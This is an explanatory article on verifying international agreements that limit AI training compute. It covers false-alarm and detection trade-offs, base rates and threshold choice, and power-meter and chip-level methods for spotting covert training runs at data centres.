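# False alarms and missed violations in monitoring AI agreements

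## Two kinds of error, and why base rates matter

Verification of an international agreement means checking that the parties keep to its rules. Arms control treaties have depended on it for decades, and researchers now propose similar checks for agreements that would limit AI development. Because the evidence is incomplete, a verifier can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm about a party that complied. With the same instrument and amount of data, a verifier who wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms. How much anyone should trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are violations.

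### A rule to check

Suppose states agree that anyone who trains an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation must declare it. Some data centre operators declare training runs. Others declare that their chips only run finished models, and a verifier watches those sites in case somebody trains a large model there in secret.

Training produces a model. Thousands of chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters.

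A compute limit caps the total arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The total is the number of chips times their speed times the running time. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second (an assumed figure), 5,000 chips reach 10^25 in about 58 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal rule might allow risky development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use compute limits instead because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify such a rule, and because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for its risk.

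*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes signals from power meters and other sensors in the data centre, taps on the links between chips, and logs that the chips keep. Each may help distinguish training from answering requests. For instance, chips that train one model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer separate requests. But Scher and Thiergart think it is likely difficult to classify chip activity from power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to hide something. They think it may be feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples.

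The rule is hypothetical, and none of the AI agreements that states had reached by December 2026 had binding verification in operation. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Their leaders' November understanding that humans must stay involved in military AI decisions appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Council of Europe's AI convention is written as a binding treaty, but Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that by September it had only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, the European Union's.

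### Two errors and one threshold

We assume that, whatever signal the verifier uses, it reduces a year of data from one data centre to a single score, which is higher the more the data look like training. The verifier raises an alarm if the score is above the alarm threshold. Each facility-year (one data centre in one year) then falls into one of four categories.

| | The operator trained in secret | The operator complied |
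|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed violation | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of real violations that raise an alarm, and it depends only on the left-hand column. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that raise one, and it depends only on the right-hand column. Proposals for AI verification tend to focus on the detection rate. Wasil and colleagues, for example, ask for warning signs that are "early" and "reliable", and by reliable they mean that the verifier would very probably detect non-compliance. A verifier who raised an alarm about every data centre every year would meet that standard, but the alarms would not help anyone tell violations from compliance. Scher and Thiergart's definition says that verification should give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. This is more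 demanding than it looks, because that confidence depends on both rates.

A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. A rate of 0.1% per hour is much less strict than 2% per facility-year, even though the figure is smaller. If the verifier scores each of the year's 8,760 hours separately and raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the threshold, a rate of 0.1% per hour would produce almost nine false alarms a year at each compliant site. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 2% per site per year, the hourly rate would have to be about one in 430,000 (if the hours are independent of one another, which in practice they are not quite).

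In the simplest textbook model, compliant sites' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Violators' scores follow a curve of the same shape centred on a higher value. The distance between the two centres, called the separation, measures how well the instrument distinguishes violators from compliant sites. With a separation of 3.7 and a threshold of about 2.05, the verifier catches 95% of violations and raises false alarms in 2% of compliant facility-years. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more violations go undetected.

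| Threshold | False-alarm rate (per facility-year) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 98.6% |
| 2.05 | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 88.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 75.8% |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 57.9% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. (The name comes from early work on radar.) The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, and ends in the upper right, where everything does. A verifier who decided by tossing a coin would fall on the straight diagonal between those corners. The slope at any point shows how much detection the verifier gains for a small increase in false alarms. This gain is large near the lower left and shrinks steadily from there.

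Changing the threshold only moves the verifier along the curve. A better instrument or more data moves the curve itself closer to the upper left corner, where detection is complete and there are no false alarms, so the verifier can improve both rates at once. If the noise is independent from month to month, the separation grows with the square root of the number of months. A full year of data gives a separation of 3.7, so two months give only about 1.5. With the false alarm rate held at 2%, the verifier catches 95% of violations with a full year of data, 29% with two months, and 16% with one.

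That is a problem, because the 5,000-chip run described earlier would finish in about two months. Wasil and colleagues want violations detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, but if a verifier waits for better statistics, the run may finish first. So there is some tradeoff between detecting a violation early and detecting it reliably.

Operators can also affect how well monitoring separates violations from compliant activity. Baker and colleagues note that verification methods often rely on sampling and approximation, so they may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state wanting to break a ban on large runs would do so covertly, perhaps by spreading one run over many modest sites that would each look only slightly odd. A 95% detection rate therefore applies only to a particular kind of violation, carried out in a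 particular way. If researchers measured it on operators who were not trying to hide, it may be far too high for operators who are. Baker and colleagues add that a party determined to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

### What an alarm is worth

Both rates are the chance of an alarm when we already know whether there was a violation. A government that receives an alarm needs to know how likely a violation is, given the alarm. This is called the precision, the share of alarms that are real, and simple counting is enough to calculate it.

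Call the base rate p, the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F, and let the verifier monitor N facility-years. Of these, N × p are violations, and a share D of them raise an alarm. The other N × (1 − p) are compliant, and a share F of those raise an alarm as well. So

true alarms = N × p × D

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × F

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The last line is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. N has dropped out, because it multiplies everything equally.

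Suppose a verifier with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate monitors 1,000 facility-years, 5 of which contain violations. On average, the 5 violations produce 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alarms, and the 995 compliant facility-years produce 995 × 0.02 = 19.9 false ones. Precision is 4.75 / 24.65, or about 19%, so about four in five alarms involve an operator who did nothing wrong.

False alarms outnumber correct ones here because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to 995 cases without a violation, while the 95% detection rate applies to only 5 violations. People new to this result often suspect a trick, because they take a 2% false-alarm rate to mean that an alarm is 98% certain to be right. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

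Odds make the mental arithmetic easier. Before the alarm, the odds of a violation are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. An alarm is D/F = 47.5 times as likely under violation as under compliance. Multiplying the two gives odds of 47.5 to 199 after the alarm, which is the same 19% probability. The instrument determines the 47.5 but does not affect the 199, which reflects how rare violations are. If 50 of the 1,000 facility-years were violations, the same instrument at the same threshold would have a precision of 71%. With one violation in 2,000 facility-years, its precision would be 2.3%.

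Nobody knows the base rate of violations for a rule that does not exist yet, and the parties to an agreement would be unlikely to agree on one. Suppose a state that distrusts its rival puts the chance of secret training at a given site at 20%, while a third country puts it at 0.1%. After the same alarm, the first should be 92% sure of a violation and the second about 4.5% sure. They can agree on every fact about the instrument and still disagree about what the alarm means, so a verifier has good reason to publish its error rates and let each party supply its own starting estimate.

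If monitoring deters cheating, violations become rarer and a smaller share of alarms are real, even though the instrument is as accurate as before. A long run of false alarms is therefore what one would expect from a regime that works, but also from one whose violators are clever enough to evade detection.

The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is good evidence of compliance here. In the example, about 975 facility-years pass without an alarm, and on average they include 0.25 missed violations. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance that a site is cheating from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,900. A party that mainly wants reassurance may find this more useful than the alarms.

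A higher threshold improves precision but misses more violations. At 3.0 in the bell-curve model, 74% of alarms are real, but the verifier misses 24% of violations, up from 5%. The model also overstates the benefit of a higher threshold, because it lets false alarms fall towards zero as the threshold rises. Real data centres also produce innocent look-alikes, in which permitted activity or a hardware quirk gives the same signal as a violation. Suppose that 1% of compliant facility-years contain one. Then about 10 compliant facility-years score just as the 5 violations do, and no threshold can separate them. Precision at a threshold of 3.0 falls from 74% to 30%, and no higher threshold can raise it above 5 in 15, or about a third.

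The solution is to add a different kind of evidence. Wasil and colleagues compare a set of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. This comparison is right about misses but leaves out false alarms, which depend on how the verifier combines the methods. Suppose two instruments each have 95% detection and 2% false alarms, and their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, detection rises to 99.75%, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 3.96% and precision drops from 19% to 11%. If the verifier waits until both agree, detection falls to about 90%, false alarms fall to 0.04%, and precision rises to 92%.

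That second figure assumes that the two instruments' errors are independent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification, which range from chip features to interviews with staff, as largely independent. That seems fair for a meter and a whistleblower, but less so for two sensors on the same rack. If an unusual but permitted workload draws power the way training does, its network traffic may well resemble training too, and the network tap then mostly repeats the power meter's mistake.

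### Choosing the threshold

The ROC curve shows the possible trade-offs between false alarms and missed violations, but the verifier must still choose one. Statisticians have two standard ways of choosing, and both use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a measurement is under violation than under compliance. In the bell-curve model, a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so setting a threshold on the score is equivalent to setting one on the likelihood ratio.

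In the older approach, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the parties fix the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, say 2%, and the verifier maximizes the chance of detecting a violation within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best method is to raise an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly 2%. Each possible measurement on the verifier's alarm list adds its probability under compliance to the false-alarm rate and its probability under violation to the detection rate. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so the verifier gets the most detection by listing the measurements with the highest ratios first and stopping when the false-alarm rate reaches 2%.

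Fixing the false-alarm rate is attractive for a treaty because negotiators can write it into the text without having to agree on how often the other side cheats or how bad cheating would be. But the base rate and the costs still matter even if the treaty doesn't mention them. A 2% false-alarm rate means about 20 false alarms a year if the agreement covers 1,000 sites and 2 if it covers 100. The detection rate then depends on the instrument, and could be 95% or 29% without anyone having decided that this is enough.

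The alternative is to minimise expected loss. Let C_F be the loss from a false alarm and C_M the loss from a miss, and assume that correct decisions carry no loss. After taking a measurement, the verifier assigns probability q to the operator violating the rule.

If the verifier raises the alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_F. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability q, and the expected cost is q × C_M. It should raise the alarm when silence is the more expensive of the two:

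q × C_M > (1 − q) × C_F

Divide both sides by (1 − q) × C_M:

q / (1 − q) > C_F / C_M

The left-hand side is the odds of a violation after the measurement. By Bayes' theorem, those are the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio:

q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p)) × likelihood ratio

Put this into the line above and move the prior odds across:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_F / C_M)

The verifier needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm when violations are rarer, and can accept weaker evidence when a miss is worse compared with a false alarm. If a justified alarm also does harm, such as causing a diplomatic crisis with a state that did cheat, the verifier subtracts that harm from C_M, because catching the violation avoids only the difference.

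With 5 violations in 1,000 facility-years, (1 − p)/p is 199. In the bell-curve model the rule then gives the following thresholds.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 3.28 | 66% | 0.05% | 87% |
| 10 | 19.9 | 2.66 | 85% | 0.39% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 95% | 2.1% | 19% |

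The bottom row nearly matches the verifier in the worked example. Someone who picks a 2% false-alarm rate because it is a round number therefore implicitly treats one missed violation as about as bad as 93 false alarms. If violations are ten times rarer and the 2% stays in the treaty, the implied figure rises to more than 900. That figure might be right for a training run that could end in catastrophe, but it would be better to choose it deliberately.

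The likelihood ratio in this rule applies to one particular measurement, while the 47.5 of a few paragraphs ago is an average over all alarms, strong and weak. At the 2% threshold, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.1, so a site that has barely crossed it has a roughly 1% chance of being in violation, compared with 19% for alarms in general. A verifier who reports only "alarm" omits this difference and would do better to report the score.

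Innocent events that look like violations limit how strong the evidence from a signal can be. If they occur in 1% of compliant facility-years, no measurement can be more than 100 times as probable under violation as under compliance. A verifier who weighs the two errors equally needs a ratio of 199 and so should never raise an alarm on that signal alone, however extreme the reading.

The costs depend on what the alarm sets in motion. Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement, as in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and mainly refers apparent non-compliance to states. An alarm that leads to a confidential request for more logs takes up some of an innocent operator's staff time. If the same score leads to a public accusation between two governments, C_F is larger by a factor that no instrument can measure and that the parties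 have to settle politically.

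## A power meter at the data centre

A power meter is probably the simplest instrument a verifier could install. It clamps around a supply cable and requires no code or data from the operator, and the verifier can seal it against tampering. Scher and Thiergart doubted that its readings could expose a determined cheat. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked the narrower question of whether one meter on the facility's supply could reveal a large training run at a site that had declared only inference. In their simulations, it usually did so within five minutes. But false alarms accumulate even at a low rate when the verifier repeats the test every five minutes, and some permitted activities produce the same power pattern as training.

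### The cycle in training power

In each iteration of training, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results before starting the next iteration together. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging. Every chip must wait for the slowest to finish, so power draw rises and falls together across the whole cluster. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, the power draw of a large cluster may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, at the end of an iteration.

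Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power. For training, they used a model that Ko and Zhu built to study how data centres disturb the electricity grid (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025). In that model, each iteration takes about a second. The calculation fills 55–80% of the iteration, and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Each simulated run has its own frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). Kimpson and colleagues also let the frequency drift during the run, because real iterations slow down when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested.

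Inference has no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive at random times and differ in length, and each server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. Power still fluctuates, but the fluctuations of different servers do not line up. The total power of 10,000 chips swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's if they fluctuate in step, but only about 100 times as much (the square root of 10,000) if they fluctuate independently. Kimpson and colleagues made training harder to detect than this suggests, because they treated all the inference as one large server whose fluctuations do not average out. In the frequency range they searched, their simulated inference fluctuated more than training did, and training stood out only because its fluctuation was concentrated at one frequency.

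### Following a cycle that drifts

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. A perfectly regular cycle appears as a narrow peak, so the obvious test for training is to look for a tall peak. This works as long as the iterations keep a steady pace. With no drift, one such test caught 98% of simulated training runs. It caught 59% when the frequency drifted by about 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because the drift spread the peak across many frequencies.

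Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed the Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works in three steps.

1. The tracker cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each. It keeps the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which it divides into 23 narrow bins.
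2. In each frame, it divides the power in every bin by the median power of that frame's bins and takes the natural logarithm, L. A typical bin gets L = 0, and a bin with 2.7 times the median power gets L = 1.
3. It then looks for the best path through the frames, where a path consists of one bin per frame. A path earns the L of every bin it passes through and pays 1 for every bin it moves up or down between frames.

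The score of the five-minute window is the best path's total, averaged over the frames:

V = (1/36) × max over paths of (sum of L along the path − number of bins moved)

There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to try one by one. But the best path to any bin has to extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame, so the tracker can work forward one frame at a time and keep only 23 candidates.

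If a training run's frequency drifts, the path can bend to follow it, because a strong line adds more to the score than the penalties for moving subtract. Inference also produces scattered strong bins, but connecting them takes many moves, and the penalties cancel most of the gain. In one example, a window of simulated inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. To reach that threshold, the bins along a path must average about 2.5 times the median power, and more if the path moves.

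### Setting the threshold

There is no formula for how these scores are distributed at compliant sites, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated such sites, ranked their scores, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, which 1% of compliant windows exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate first, as in the Neyman–Pearson approach. At the compliant sites, inference had 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models to new tasks, shared the rest. The threshold therefore allows for some weak lines in the background. At a violating site, one large training run replaced the inference.

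The main experiment used 200 windows of 300 seconds for each of the two classes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99% at 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, where the drift is larger than the typical frequency. Kimpson and colleagues also approximated the theoretically best test, which uses the exact average spectrum of each class. This approximation detected every run, so the tracker was at most 4 percentage points worse.

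The meter can be simple, but it must be faster than an ordinary billing meter. The results hold if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. If each reading is averaged over a full second, detection falls to 32% however often the meter reports, because a second covers about one whole cycle, so the high and low phases average out.

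The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain even within the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 2 of the 200 compliant windows exceeded it, and 2 in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. More simulated windows would narrow that range, but at a real site the verifier would need other compliant data to set the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using either past readings known to contain no training or artificial traces derived from the readings themselves. The first option requires the verifier to be sure that an operator it does not trust was not training during some past period. If the operator was secretly training then, the threshold will be too high and the verifier will miss later runs.

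### From five minutes to a year

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, one compliant site raises about 2.9 false alarms a day, or roughly 1,050 a year. If the windows are independent, the site has a 94% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. With 100 compliant sites, the total is about 105,000 a year, more than any inspectorate could follow up.

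The verifier could limit each site to one false alarm a year by raising the threshold until only about one in 105,000 windows triggered a false alarm. But it would still be judging each window in isolation, even though a large training run lasts for weeks. A day of slightly suspicious windows is much stronger evidence than one odd window, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into one decision about the run.

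They first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated compliant windows. The p-value is the share that scored at least as high, with the window itself counted among them:

p = (1 + number of compliant windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001

The verifier then converts p into a multiplier, 1 / (2√p), and keeps a running product of the multipliers. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

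| Compliant windows that scored at least as high | p | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1,250 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.0002 | 35 |

The product is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the operator's compliance in every window. If the operator complies, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000. The verifier can therefore check the product after every window, indefinitely, and still keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 0.1%. If the operator is training, an alarm can come after only ten minutes, because two windows that outscore all 5,000 compliant ones bring the product to 1,250.

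Kimpson and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated compliant days and got 3 false alarms. That is 0.15%, which is consistent with the promised 0.1% given so few alarms. They also tried counting the windows above the 1% threshold. Counting gave 2 false alarms in 2,000 days, but it caught fewer disguised runs and requires the verifier to decide in advance how long to watch. The running product still caught 87% of runs within a day under the strongest disguise they tested. In a small-scale experiment, that disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

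The 0.1% applies each time the test starts from $1, so the number of false alarms depends on how often the verifier restarts it. If the verifier restarts the test every day at 100 compliant sites, it should expect up to 100 × 365 × 0.001 = 36.5 false alarms a year. At the earlier example's base rate of one violation in 200 facility-years, 100 sites would have one real violation every two years on average, and up to 73 false alarms in the same time. If the verifier never restarts the tests, it should expect at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 false alarms in total, however long the agreement lasts, provided the test's assumptions hold.

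A verifier who never restarts the test is slow to notice a run that starts late. The multipliers average 1 at a compliant site only because a few large ones offset many small ones, and a typical window shrinks the product by about 18%. After one compliant day the product is around 10^-24. An operator who then starts training without any disguise has at least an hour and a half before the product can reach 1,000. After a compliant month the delay is at least 39 hours, and after a compliant year it is about 20 days, a third of the 58-day run described earlier. A disguised run would take much longer to detect. Kimpson and colleagues did not face this problem because their simulated runs began when the test did.

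One compromise is to restart every month, which gives about 1.2 false alarms a year across the 100 sites. Another is to restart every day but act only if the same site raises an alarm two days in a row. An undisguised two-month training run would easily trigger alarms on consecutive days. If false alarms are random and independent from day to day, two in a row at the same site would occur only about once in 27 years across the 100 sites.

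### Innocent look-alikes

Many false alarms would have causes other than chance. The tracker detects a persistent cycle in the power, and training is only one possible source. Another source that runs every day raises an alarm every day, so requiring a second alarm does not filter it out. If 2 of the 100 compliant sites have such a source, a test that restarts daily produces about 730 false alarms a year from those two sites, compared with 36 from chance.

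Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a more detailed analysis of the same readings could help. They built three classifiers that used features of the power signal beyond the tracker's score, such as the shape of each cycle. All three separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. The researchers then set the classifiers to a 1% false-alarm rate and tested them on five activities that train no model, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, a cycling power controller, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Each classifier flagged each of the five in at least 97% of cases. No analysis of the meter's readings can distinguish two activities that draw power on the same schedule, because the readings are the same for both.

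How often this would happen depends on which look-alikes are common at real sites. Some come from the hardware. On a single A100, an Nvidia AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a 0.31–0.45 Hz cycle that the chip's own power management produced whenever the load varied. That is inside the range the tracker searches. But the controllers on different chips should run independently, so in a cluster of 10,000 chips their combined cycle should be only about 100 times as large as on one chip, while the cycle of a training run is 10,000 times as large. This look-alike is therefore probably much less of a problem for a whole facility than for one chip.

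Equipment shared by a whole site could produce a stronger cycle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in Northern Virginia that lasted for months and that the utility eventually traced to a single data centre campus. This is much too fast to resemble training, but a meter that takes two instantaneous readings a second would record it as a 0.7 Hz cycle, for the same reason that a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 96% of the oscillation, and a meter that takes 20 readings a second would record it at 5.3 Hz, well outside the search range. Two readings a second may be enough to detect training, but the risk of this kind of false alarm is a good reason for the verifier to buy a faster meter.

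Inference can also become periodic when an operator runs it in bulk, for example to test a model on thousands of prepared questions. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this on groups of one to four chips. They kept 32 requests running at once and gave every reply the same length. Each set of 32 started together and finished at about the same time, so the power rose and fell as one set replaced another. Across 22 combinations of model and hardware, the cycle lasted between 2.5 and 26 seconds, and in 4 of them it was short enough to fall within the tracker's range. Shorter replies would bring more combinations within that range. With replies a quarter as long, requests took 1.7 seconds on average, which suggests a cycle of about 0.6 Hz, well inside the range of training.

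This workload was artificially regular. When Wang and colleagues replayed a steady stretch of recorded user traffic on two chips, both stayed near their power limit with only a few brief dips. In a large facility, separate servers would also drift out of step unless something kept them synchronised. Bulk inference therefore seems more likely than chatbots to cause false alarms, mainly at sites where one such job uses most of the chips.

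Kimpson and colleagues mention another kind of inference that could have a training-like cycle. A server answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of intense calculation, and then generates the reply piece by piece. Some operators give the first stage its own pool of servers. Under constant demand, these servers repeat similar bursts of calculation and data transfer, much as training does. The measurements by Wang and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because long prompts kept a chip within a few percent of its power limit, so any cycle would have been small. However, the same chip also generated the replies in those tests, so a separate pool could behave differently.

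Permitted fine-tuning is the hardest case because it is itself a form of training. An agreement that restricts only very large runs would presumably let operators fine-tune existing models, and fine-tuning alternates between calculation and exchange just as the restricted runs do. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and describe a regular power cycle, with a further drop whenever the system saves its progress. In the simulated compliant sites, fine-tuning took up only 5% of the peak power, so the threshold allows for very little of it. A site that mainly did fine-tuning would probably trigger an alarm every day. To rule out a violation, the verifier would have to know how large the run was, which can't be determined from the frequency of the cycle. Total energy may not settle the question either, because Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert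 Compute?* that energy alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation a dishonest operator could hide.

One remedy is a catalogue of known lines. Gravitational-wave researchers list the lines their own instruments produce and discard any candidate signal at a listed frequency. A verifier could do the same for each facility. It would need enough access to identify which equipment causes each line, and the oscillation in Virginia shows that this can take a long investigation. More seriously, the verifier would ignore every frequency on the list. If it lists 0.31–0.45 Hz because of the chips' power management, it gives up 10% of the search range, and an operator who knows the list can slow its training iterations until their frequency falls within that band.

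A catalogue also works better for hardware than for software. A power controller may keep roughly the same frequency for years, but the cycle of bulk inference changes with the model, the length of the replies and the number of chips. Storing one model's parameters in a more compact format shortened its cycle from 6.9 to 4.8 seconds. The operator would have to report every such change, and the verifier would have to decide whether to believe each report.

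### What real measurements could add

The main limitation of all these results is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measured facility data. Their model of training rests on published measurements, but they devised the model of inference themselves from the known behaviour of inference software, and chose the size of the fluctuations without checking them against measured power. The false-alarm rate depends entirely on the inference model, so the real rate is unknown. The 0.1% guarantee does not solve this, because it assumes that the 5,000 simulated windows resemble those at the real site. It also assumes that windows are independent, while a real facility may run the same unusual job for weeks.

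In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power of Nvidia H100 chips during training, fine-tuning and inference, with up to 16 servers working on one training job, and published the data. They took ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. But the readings come from sensors inside the servers, and the researchers calculated the power of a whole facility from a model. Wang and colleagues list facility-level measurements as future work. Small experiments are a poor substitute, because much of the cycle comes from chips waiting for one another. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, the cycle was only about 0.4% of the chip's power.

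Grid engineers have recordings from larger sites. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes real load traces from the training of large models, which show slow cycles, sometimes with faster fluctuations of 5–30 Hz on top. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings with periods from one second to a few tens of seconds. These recordings support the basic idea that training is visible in a facility's power. The slower swings also suggest that the 96% detection rate may be too optimistic, since the tracker does not search for cycles longer than about 3.3 seconds. Operators also increasingly install batteries to smooth their load, for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could hide the cycle. The verifier would then have to put its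 meter between the chips and the battery.

The verifier could also search for slower cycles, but this would need longer frames and admit more look-alikes. If the search range started at 0.1 Hz instead of 0.3 Hz, it would cover 17 of the 22 bulk-inference cycles that Wang and colleagues measured, compared with 4 now.

Recordings of training can improve estimates of the detection rate, but a verifier can establish the false-alarm rate only from recordings of compliant sites. To be 95% confident that the daily test raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of days, the verifier would need about 3,000 site-days without a false alarm, equivalent to 100 facilities for a month. It would also have to know that all of them were complying. The operators of the largest data centres are the obvious source of such recordings, but Vercellino and colleagues note that these operators rarely disclose their facilities'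 loads, which they treat as commercially sensitive.

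## Measurements taken at the chip

A meter on the whole facility adds up thousands of chips, so its readings mix unrelated jobs together. Measurements at each chip keep those jobs separate. Two experiments tried this on Nvidia GPUs, the processors that most AI developers use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy using sensors already built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% using a probe clamped to a chip's power supply. Both are good classifiers, but if cheating is as rare as it would probably be in practice, most alarms from the first would be false. The second study has too few recordings of permitted work to show that its alarms would be much better.

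### Built-in counters and an external probe

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from each chip once a second: how busy the processor was, how busy its memory was, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the chip and its host computer. None of these readings reveals a model's parameters or training data, and collecting them does not slow the chip. The researchers ran training, inference and unrelated programs, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each, including average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, then estimated the probability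 that each window came from training.

Nvidia chips update their power reading only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Yang and Adámek (2023) found in *Part-time Power Measurements* that the sensor on the A100 and the H100 samples power for only 25% of the running time. It can easily miss an event that lasts a few hundredths of a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe was fast enough to catch such events. It is a coil that fits around the supply cable and responds to changes in current. They recorded its output about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time, and made 930 recordings of ordinary workloads on one H200. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 were of inference, across 17 families of language models. The other 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Training differs from inference in that each step ends with an optimiser update,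 in which the chip rewrites the model's parameters. The chip spends most of the update moving data in and out of memory, so the current briefly fluctuates less and more slowly.

Their classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. The 97% is the share of recordings it correctly classified as training, inference or non-AI. The classifier still got about 95% right after the researchers cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so a working probe could probably sample much more slowly than theirs.

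Readings from the built-in counters reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them, and prevents the operator from replacing the monitoring program. Without that hardware, their error rates apply only to operators who report honestly. Forgery is less of a problem when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machine. An independent power meter also provides a partial check. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters with a smart plug at the wall and found that, for ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the chip reported. A facility meter could check the total in the same way, though not each chip.

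A probe bypasses the operator's software, but somebody has to install it in the server and make sure it stays there. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. A cluster of 5,000 chips would need 5,000 probes unless one probe could cover several chips, which they did not test. They also note that other researchers have used physical signals like these to work out a model's architecture and even its parameters, so an operator complying with the agreement could still have a good reason to refuse the probes.

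### Unfamiliar models and chips

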